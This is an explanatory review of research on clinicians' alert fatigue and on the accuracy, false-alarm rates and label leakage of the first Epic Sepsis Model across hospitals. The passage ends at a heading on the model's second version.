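In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested overload and desensitisation as causes of alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at community health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

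The researchers could not measure overload directly, so they used indirect measures from the records. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and how many other illnesses the patients had. They could not check more than a million alerts by hand to see which were uninformative, so they instead counted repeats, meaning alerts that a clinician had already seen for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats.

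Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%), and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so an acceptance rate of 20% would drop to 14% with one more reminder per visit. The amount of work made no detectable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders.

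That drop may not reflect less attention. Suppose a doctor reads every reminder but has time to act on only the most important one at each visit. If the number of reminders rose from 3.2 per visit, the median in this study, to 4.2, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error.

Some of the results don't fit the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, and those who received more reminders accepted more drug warnings. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines, explains the first finding. The finding that the amount of work didn't matter is weak evidence against overload, because the number of visits per year can distinguish full-time from part-time clinicians but not a hectic afternoon from a calm one, and the records didn't cover interruptions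 or time pressure.

The effect of repeated alerts is hard to interpret because every explanation predicts it. A repeat adds to what the clinician must read, is familiar, and is usually useless because the clinician has already considered it. Ancker and colleagues counted the effect as evidence of overload, but it is at least as good evidence of reasoned disregard.

Clinicians were also more likely to override a repeated alert if they had overridden the first one. They overrode 87.9% of repeat reminders about a patient if they had overridden the first, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This suggests that many clinicians were standing by a decision about a particular patient. But part of the gap probably comes from clinicians who override nearly everything, including both first alerts and repeats.

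Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how complicated the patients were and how many warnings were repeats. The researchers suggest one possible explanation is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. If that is right, the same warning may be more useful to a clinician who knows less about the drug, which again fits the idea that clinicians use judgment when they disregard warnings.

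### Do responses fade?

To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they launched. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and by late in the season more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. The test was small, with monthly data from 46 clinicians. The clinicians were also receiving thousands of other reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before these six appeared.

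*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) provides the best-known evidence for desensitisation. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% per time period, a decline too steady to be chance, but was still between 30% and 40% at the end. *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* (Health Data Management) reports that each period lasted two weeks and that the rate started at about 50% and levelled off at 35%. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as weekly, but a weekly fall of 2.7% would have left the rate at about 19% by the end.

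Physicians' referrals to the trial also fell, from about 33% to 9% according to Health Data Management, much faster than their responses. If both figures are shares of all alerts, physicians referred about two-thirds of the patients whose alerts they answered at the start and only a quarter by the end. They often still answered the alerts but found fewer patients to refer, perhaps because they had already approached the most suitable ones. If they had simply gone numb to the alerts, they would have stopped answering. Embi and Leonard randomly assigned physicians to receive the alerts, but that can't rule out a shrinking pool of suitable patients, because the decline occurred among physicians who all received them.

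Responses to other alerts have taken longer to decline. At UCLA Health in California, physicians' response rate to a depression alert stayed between 50% and 60% from September 2017 to January 2019. It began to fall only after the number of other alerts in the same visits doubled. If physicians had been growing desensitised to the depression alert itself, the rate should have fallen sooner.

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.7 million drug alerts shown to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the order, without a pop-up. The trend in overrides turned upward after 12 months. The override rate was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months of the study than in the first 12, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts. The number of alerts also increased after the first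 year, so the effects of time and volume are hard to separate. Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the extra overrides were appropriate, so the doctors may have become less attentive or better at spotting useless alerts.

Evidence over longer periods is scarce because researchers seldom study the same system more than once. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 hospital studies, only five of which reported results from more than one period after launch. Nearly half of the results came from the first six months.

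### When other alerts spoil a good one

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), a UCLA study, offers the clearest evidence that clinicians' experience of other alerts affects how they treat a useful one. It examined responses to a passive alert that appears on the doctor's screen when a patient's questionnaire answers suggest at least mild depression. The doctor can use the alert to add a diagnosis, open clinical guidance or record what they have done, and the study counted any of these as a response. It covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months.

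They compared the response rate with the number of reminders of all kinds that the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. The rates below are adjusted for differences between physicians and between patients.

| Reminders seen in the previous 90 days | Response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125–333 | 42% |
| 334–720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Other alerts in the same visit mattered less. Physicians responded to the depression alert 35% of the time when it was the only one and 30% of the time when there were at least three others. This effect was clear only among physicians in the middle two rows of the table. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians in the bottom row were already so fatigued that a few more alerts made no difference.

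Physicians' responses depended more on the alerts they had seen over the past three months than on other alerts in the same visit, and the overall response rate fell gradually after the number of alerts went up. This pattern looks more like learning than overload in the moment. Physicians who see many alerts of mixed quality may come to expect less from all of them, including those with a clear trigger and useful options.

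Heavy workload could still explain the results, since physicians who see more alerts probably also see more patients, and the analysis did not adjust for this. Murad and colleagues found similar results when they controlled for lasting differences between physicians, but this doesn't account for periods when a physician was unusually busy.

A physician who doesn't respond to an alert may still be attending to the patient's depression. Psychiatrists responded to 8% of the alerts, compared with 35% for internal medicine doctors, presumably because psychiatrists were already treating the depression and had little use for the options. Physicians overall were evidently still using information about the patient to decide which alerts to answer, since they responded more often when the questionnaire score was higher and less often when the record already listed depression.

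Ancker and colleagues cite a smaller study that comes closer to measuring alert fatigue because it counted inappropriate overrides. Expert reviewers examined interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. Of the factors they considered, only the number of less important alerts shown at the same time was linked to inappropriate overrides. Ancker and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered the content fell by 41%.

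Van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But the alerts in those studies also differed in quality, which could have hidden an effect of the number of alerts.

### Learning from false alarms

According to Ancker and colleagues, human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has established in other settings that false alarms make people less responsive. People learn that an alarm is unreliable, sometimes without being aware of it. Some of these studies also suggest that frequent false alarms worsen performance on the task they interrupt.

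People may respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to be real, a pattern called probability matching. For example, someone who has found that an alarm is real one time in ten might respond to it about one time in ten. If they can't tell real alarms from false ones, they will catch only about a tenth of the real emergencies.

Hospital staff react similarly to unreliable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and other signs, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Several linked frequent false alerts to slower or fewer responses, and in some cases staff switched the alarms off. These devices are more like bedside alarms than EHR pop-ups, so the findings support the general mechanism but are weak evidence of how strong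 it is for drug or sepsis alerts.

The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative, and one clinician could not recall ever catching a new case because of them. Still, the clinicians were willing to put up with false alarms because sepsis is so serious.

### How clinicians describe it

The 20 Australian junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues described several experiences as alert fatigue. Sometimes they did not notice an alert. This happened mainly with passive alerts, but one doctor's eyes would also "gloss over" warnings about expiring medication orders.

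More often, they recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. They had usually read it properly the first time, decided that it wasn't relevant and relied on that judgement afterwards. Many considered this efficient and did not feel fatigued by it. But they could mistake one alert for another when the two looked alike, as allergy and interaction warnings did in one doctor's system.

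Working out what an ambiguous or complicated alert meant and how to respond did tire the doctors. Some eventually gave up and began to dismiss such alerts quickly. A fast dismissal can therefore come from a doctor who recognises the alert or from one who has stopped trying, and a slow response can reflect either careful thought or confusion. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times can't measure alert fatigue on their own, and recommend asking clinicians as well. Interviews are also incomplete, because doctors can't report alerts they never noticed.

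These accounts give some support to every explanation. As evidence of overload, the doctors described ward rounds, night shifts and up to ten alerts in a single encounter, on top of pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages. As evidence of desensitisation, one said that after seeing an alert 20 times in a day, "you just stop paying attention to it", whatever its colour. Some became more careful after making a mistake, then slipped back into clicking through alerts.

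But the doctors objected to the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or arrived together. One compared repeated alerts to the boy who cried wolf. Others had become suspicious of alerts in general after seeing too many irrelevant ones, which is consistent with the UCLA figures. The doctors were more tolerant of alerts that matched their responsibilities. One was always grateful for warnings about discharge medicines, because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible.

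New doctors also learned to see alerts as a nuisance by watching colleagues click through them with obvious annoyance. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume that someone else would handle it. None of the three explanations predicts these behaviors, and a hospital could improve every alert without changing the habits that new doctors pick up from colleagues.

General practitioners have similar complaints. Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies from the UK, Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, all based mainly on doctors' own accounts. The doctors said they received too many reminders, doubted that they were accurate or relevant, and had too little time to deal with them in short consultations. They still valued reminders as a safeguard against missing something important, and some doubted themselves after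 ignoring one. These doctors seem to want help but distrust much of what they get, which fits their accounts better than Litchfield's description of the disregard of important reminders as "chronic negligence".

### Why the cause matters

The evidence favours reasoned disregard as the main reason clinicians dismiss alerts, with overload adding to the problem when several alerts appear together. Reasoned disregard explains why clinicians dismiss repeated alerts, stand by earlier decisions, and respond more to severe depression than to mild depression. Desensitisation through repetition alone has the weakest support, because the one clear decline in responses has another plausible cause, and responses to most of the new reminders in New York did not decline.

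This conclusion is tentative because none of the studies of EHR alerts varied how often alerts were right while keeping the number of alerts the same. Most also measured whether clinicians responded, but not whether they should have. Reasoned disregard is harmless if clinicians ignore only useless alerts. It becomes alert fatigue when they start ignoring good alerts too, and the UCLA results suggest this happens.

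If desensitisation were the main cause, hospitals could retire old alerts or change how they look. If the main cause were overload, they could hold back minor alerts, even accurate ones, when a more important one is due. Murad and colleagues suggest this kind of rationing. If the main cause were reasoned disregard, hospitals would need alerts that are right more often. Telling clinicians to read every pop-up more carefully would do little, because they would soon find again that most are useless.

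Removing repeated alerts makes sense for both overload and reasoned disregard, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that it may be a promising way to reduce overrides. For the hip patient, someone could correct the old allergy entry to list itching as a side effect of opioids. Her doctors would then no longer see the same false warning with every dose they order, and would have more reason to read the next allergy alert.

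## Why did the first Epic sepsis model raise so many false alarms?

Most alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v1) were false. One reason is that sepsis is uncommon even among hospital patients, so a moderately accurate alert will mostly flag people who don't have it. The model was also less accurate in outside tests than Epic had reported, especially before clinicians acted on a suspected infection.

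### What the score was

Epic developed ESM v1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki that the company considered hundreds of variables and kept about 50 (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*). Aquino (2019) lists many of them, including age, temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood counts, creatinine, chronic illnesses such as diabetes, feeding tubes and intravenous lines, and various drugs. Lactate, which clinicians often measure when they suspect sepsis, was not on the list.

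The score is meant to be a percentage. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the estimated probability that the patient will develop sepsis, given what the record contains at that moment. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Even if the estimates were exactly right, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would never develop sepsis.

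Aquino describes Saint Louis University Hospital, which set the threshold at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. When a patient's score reached the threshold, a pop-up prompted the clinician to open a set of sepsis orders. The clinician could instead record that the symptoms did not fit sepsis, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment was already under way.

The hospital had good reason to try the model. Its previous alert used the SIRS criteria, and the hospital's director of clinical chemistry recalled that "pretty much everybody presenting to our hospital triggered it". Siwicki reports that Epic's own analysis found the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS and identified about 10% more of those with sepsis. Because SIRS flagged so many patients, a hospital could switch to the model, get fewer false alarms and still have a great many.

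Hundreds of US hospitals adopted ESM v1. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* explains that the tool did not need Food and Drug Administration review. Epic's documentation reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

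The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. AUROC measures how often the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, but several reports, including MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), treated it as the share of patients classified correctly. That share was about 80%, which sounds better but is less useful, because a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% of patients correctly, the proportion who did not have sepsis.

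With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) puts the resulting sensitivity at 33%, the specificity at 83% and the positive predictive value at 12%.

An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet recognised the illness, so the Michigan team looked for patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of sepsis beginning. The model flagged 183 of them, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Pew describes this as 7% of the patients whose antibiotics were late, which makes the model look worse than it was. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got antibiotics in time, so about 680 did not. Adding the 183 flagged patients gives roughly 870 with late antibiotics,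 so the model flagged about one in five of them.

The alerts were still inefficient, because clinicians would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment was late.

Published figures for the number needed to evaluate also differ. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation and Patient Safety Solutions both give 15 for what seems to be the same approach. Eight fits the counts better, since 6,971 divided by 843 is 8.3. If clinicians reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need to evaluate 109 to find one case.

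False alarms can also recur for the same patient. In a podcast interview quoted by MedCity News, Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the Michigan study, described a patient with a rapidly worsening lung disease. The patient was breathless and had a fast pulse, so the record system flagged possible sepsis two or three times a day. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

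Clinicians' responses to the alerts have differed widely between hospitals. At Saint Louis in 2019, clinicians responded to perhaps 50–60% of alerts within half an hour. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

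### How rarity produces false alarms

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who get a true alert, and the denominator is that share plus the share who get a false alert.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 7% of them develop sepsis, as at Michigan. That makes 70 patients with sepsis and 930 without. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model flags about 23 of the 70 and misses 47. With a specificity of 83%, it wrongly flags 17% of the 930, or about 158. Clinicians therefore get alerts on 181 patients, of whom 23 have sepsis, and the PPV is about 13%. (The study's 12% comes from unrounded figures.)

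The false alerts outnumber the true ones mainly because there are 13 times as many patients without sepsis as with it. If the model caught all 70 cases but still wrongly flagged 158 patients, the PPV would rise only to 31%. If the sensitivity stayed at 33% and the specificity rose to 95%, the model would produce about 47 false alerts and the PPV would be 33%.

The same arithmetic explains much of the apparent conflict between Michigan's results and those of an earlier test in Colorado. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, studied 8,206 hospitalisations at five UCHealth hospitals in 2017. At a threshold of 5, they found a PPV of 44%, more than three times Michigan's.

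But the Colorado figures imply a specificity of about 81%, so a patient without sepsis was about as likely to set off a false alert there as in Michigan. Sepsis was much more common in the Colorado study, at 18% of hospitalisations. The model flagged 66% of those cases, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would have been about 21% if only 7% of patients had had sepsis. Most of the gap between the two hospitals' PPVs therefore comes from prevalence. The Colorado team defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, so some of the difference in prevalence may reflect how the two teams counted cases.

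### Raising and lowering the threshold

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more cases of sepsis. The better the scores separate patients with sepsis from patients without it, the fewer cases the hospital will miss for a given reduction in false alarms.

The table below illustrates this for the same 1,000 patients. The second row uses the figures observed at Michigan. The other rows are calculated on the assumption that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to give Michigan's AUROC of 0.63. This is a simplification, but at Michigan's specificity it predicts a sensitivity of 31%, close to the observed 33%.

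| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | Sepsis cases missed | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 42 | 28 | 385 | 10% |
| 6, as at Michigan | 23 | 47 | 158 | 13% |
| Higher | 8 | 62 | 47 | 15% |
| Much higher | 2 | 68 | 9 | 19% |

Raising the threshold from 6 to the "higher" setting removes 111 false alerts but misses 15 of the 23 sepsis cases the model had detected. Clinicians would see far fewer pop-ups, which may help, but each remaining alert would be only slightly more likely to be true.

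Even if the model had achieved an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's reported range, most of its alerts would have been false. By this calculation, it would have produced about 46 true alerts instead of 23 for the same 158 false alerts. That is a PPV of only 22%, so more than three-quarters of alerts at that setting would still have been false.

According to Aquino, Epic's documentation gave more encouraging figures, with a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. But 40 is far above the range that Epic suggested for alerts, and a hospital that used that threshold would presumably miss most sepsis cases.

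The right threshold also depends on how many alerts staff have time to answer. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) applies a mathematical model of this problem to Epic scores from 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. It argues that hospitals often choose a threshold from predicted risk alone. It finds that a model with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC, even when each uses the best threshold for the available staff. A hospital with one sepsis nurse on duty overnight may do better with a few alerts the nurse can follow up than with a longer list that contains more true cases.

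### Learning from the bill

The Michigan researchers thought their AUROC was so much lower than Epic's mainly because of how Epic had defined sepsis when it developed the model. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference.

To train a sepsis model, developers must label each past patient as having had sepsis or not. Epic took its labels from the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. Hospitals, and even departments within a hospital, apply these codes differently. Suppose the hip patient described earlier develops sepsis from her urinary infection, but the hospital bills only for the fracture and the infection. The training data would count her as a patient without sepsis, and training would slightly lower the model's scores for patients like her. Another patient might get a sepsis code after precautionary antibiotics for what turned out to be something else.

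Andrew Wong told MedCity News that the model was in effect trained to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis". The Michigan study defined sepsis using clinical criteria similar to those of the CDC and Medicare. It used diagnosis codes for some patients, but only alongside both abnormal vital signs or blood tests and signs of organ dysfunction.

The labels could also date sepsis too late, because Epic set its onset at the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. If clinicians recognised a case six hours late, the training data recorded it as starting six hours late. A case they never recognised might not be recorded at all, even though alerts would be most valuable for patients whose sepsis is recognised late or missed.

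Clinical criteria are a better guide to who has sepsis, but they don't solve the timing problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model could therefore alert clinicians several hours before a patient meets that definition, but still later than they would have wanted to start treatment.

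### Scores that follow the doctor's orders

ESM v1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. In the training data, patients with a sepsis code had usually received antibiotics, so an antibiotic order predicted the code well. At the bedside, the order is of little use as a warning because the doctor who placed it already suspects an infection.

Suppose the doctor examines the hip patient at noon, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the model recalculates the patient's score with the new order included, and the score passes 6. The alert is correct, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. If researchers count every score up to the patient's discharge, the alert still counts as a success. Researchers call this label leakage, because the data used to make the prediction already contains information about the answer.

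Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from such late scores. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and calculated the results in three ways, all with a threshold of 6. The first used each patient's highest score during the whole stay. The second used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third also excluded scores from after a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

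| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the first row, the model looks excellent, with an AUROC even higher than Epic's. In the third row, its scores are no better than chance. The third row is the most relevant to clinicians because they had usually acted before the patient formally met the criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, they had already placed at least one of the four orders by then, most often the lactate test.

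The antibiotic predictor can't account for the whole decline, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when a clinician first acted, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of the decline in Epic's model may be unrelated to leakage from orders.

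The method may also be slightly unfair to any model, because it uses the highest score before the clock stops, and the clock stops early for most patients with sepsis. A patient who stays for four days without sepsis or any of these orders has many more chances to reach a high score. This might help explain why the AUROC fell just below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that patients with sepsis tended to score lower than the rest.

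Still, the comparison between the two models supports the view of Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher. In a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Wiens said that some of the model's data probably reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The Colorado study had found a hint of this five years earlier, when patients' scores reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew the first lactate sample, although the delay was partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

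Early warning should matter most in emergency departments, since many patients arrive with sepsis already developing. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston during 2023. In 7,183 visits (5%), a pop-up alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a patient who had scored 6 or more. Among visits with both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was 0 minutes, and the alert came after sepsis had begun in half of them.

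When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%. These figures count an alert as false even for a patient with sepsis if it came after sepsis began or more than six hours before. Over the whole visit and any hospital stay that followed, the model flagged 41% of sepsis cases, and 31% of flagged patients had sepsis. So about two-thirds of the alerts were for patients who never had sepsis, and most of the rest were badly timed. The exact split is uncertain because the paper reports 550 well-timed alerts in one place and 1,126 in another.

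Ostermayer and colleagues also compared the model with an alert that fired at random and stressed that the two had similar specificity. This is a weak criticism, because any alert that fires for only 5% of patients will not fire for most patients without sepsis. The random alert had a sensitivity of 1.3%, so the model was clearly detecting something. A more serious limitation is that clinicians could see the alerts during the study. Alerts may have prompted some of them to order the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient count as a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

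### The same weights in different hospitals

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes ESM v1 as a regression with static coefficients. Every hospital therefore used coefficients that Epic had derived from three other health systems. Those coefficients may work badly where patients are sicker or doctors order tests and antibiotics more readily.

In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several chronic conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to detect among very sick patients, who may have a fast pulse,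 low blood pressure or abnormal blood counts for other reasons.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each hospital. The AUROC tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, it was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance. At the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. However, one hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with 6.5% had only 0.60.

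From these results, Lyons and colleagues concluded that the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. The model may rank patients by risk better in those hospitals, but a larger share of its alerts there could be false. Suppose two hospitals set their thresholds so that each wrongly flags 17% of patients without sepsis. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a hospital with an AUROC of 0.72 and a sepsis rate of 4% would have a PPV of about 10%. One with an AUROC of 0.54 and a sepsis rate of 12% would have a PPV of about 14%. The second hospital's scores would be almost uninformative, and its PPV would be higher only because more of its patients had sepsis.

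Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval lies below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. The average covers 922,754 hospital stays, but the eleven results are not fully independent. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same medical centre, so they probably share many patients, and the other nine hospitals belong to a single network. The results also differed so much between hospitals (I² of 99.7%) that a hospital could not rely on either the average or Epic's figures and would have had to test the model on its own patients.

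### When Covid-19 arrived

The number of alerts a model produces can also change within one hospital when the hospital's patients change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many patients in four health systems reached a score of 6 each day, allowing at most one alert per patient per day.

Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case in each system, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on a typical day, and 953 of them (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after the first case, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but 1,363 of them (21%) set off an alert. Two weeks later, the hospitals had just over 1,500 alerts a day.

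The percentage of patients with alerts rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled elective operations, and people coming in for planned surgery are usually fairly healthy. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the percentage would have risen to about 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The number actually rose by 43%, so the remaining and newly admitted patients must have had higher scores.

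The extra alerts weren't necessarily false. The study did not check which patients had sepsis, and Covid-19 can itself cause life-threatening organ dysfunction. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, despite a large difference in alerts. AUROC, which measures this ranking, depends only on the order of the scores. If a new illness raises everyone's score by the same amount, the order doesn't change, but many more patients pass a fixed threshold.

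The extra alerts burdened nurses even if many were accurate. Hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mostly for bacterial infections, and some steps may not have suited patients with a virus. Nurses at the University of Michigan said there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient.

### Epic's reply

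Epic disputed the 2021 Michigan study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the setup hypothetical and said the researchers had chosen a low threshold. Such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one to reduce false positives. Epic also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it. It told Pew that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had failed to mention two earlier studies of the model.

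The argument about the threshold is weak. Six is within the range Epic suggested, and the hospital's operations committee had chosen it for Michigan's real alerts. Saint Louis and the Houston hospitals also used it in their emergency departments. More importantly, AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so a different choice could not have raised it above 0.63. Because the weights in ESM v1 were fixed, adjusting the threshold was also the main way a hospital could tune the model. A higher threshold could have given the Michigan clinicians fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than two-thirds of cases.

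Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, a number from the Michigan study itself. An earlier alert could have mattered a great deal for those patients, but only if clinicians had noticed these 183 alerts among nearly 7,000 and acted on them in time.

Epic's point about definitions is stronger, and the Michigan researchers largely accepted it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Singh considered a definition based on billing codes imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. On Twitter, Singh asked people not to mock Epic, but argued that a company should face more scrutiny if it sells its own models and also controls the platform others use to run theirs.

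The Colorado results give Epic some support on this point. Bennett and colleagues also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, and their AUROC of 0.73 was close to Epic's range. Their study, one of those Epic cited in the model's defence, found ESM v1 more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score (AUROC 0.62).

After the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had reported fewer deaths from sepsis and faster antibiotic treatment. Those claims are about the combined effect of the alerts and the staff who respond to them. A hospital might see such improvements even if the model rarely flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it, for instance because the hospital had assigned a pharmacist to follow up every alert.

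Differences in definition can't explain all the false alarms. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the model, they also ran ESM v1 silently on the same patients at four health systems, using Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, matching the top of Epic's range at the best site. These tests included people who only visited the emergency department, many of whom are probably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Yet with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 7% and 14% of flagged patients, depending on the site, went on to meet the criteria for sepsis.

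## Did the second version of the Epic model solve the problem?

The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v2) is clearly better than the first at telling patients with sepsis from other patients, even when researchers count only the scores from before doctors acted. But it still raises many false alarms. In three large external tests from 2026, about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged never met the criteria for sepsis.

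### What Epic changed

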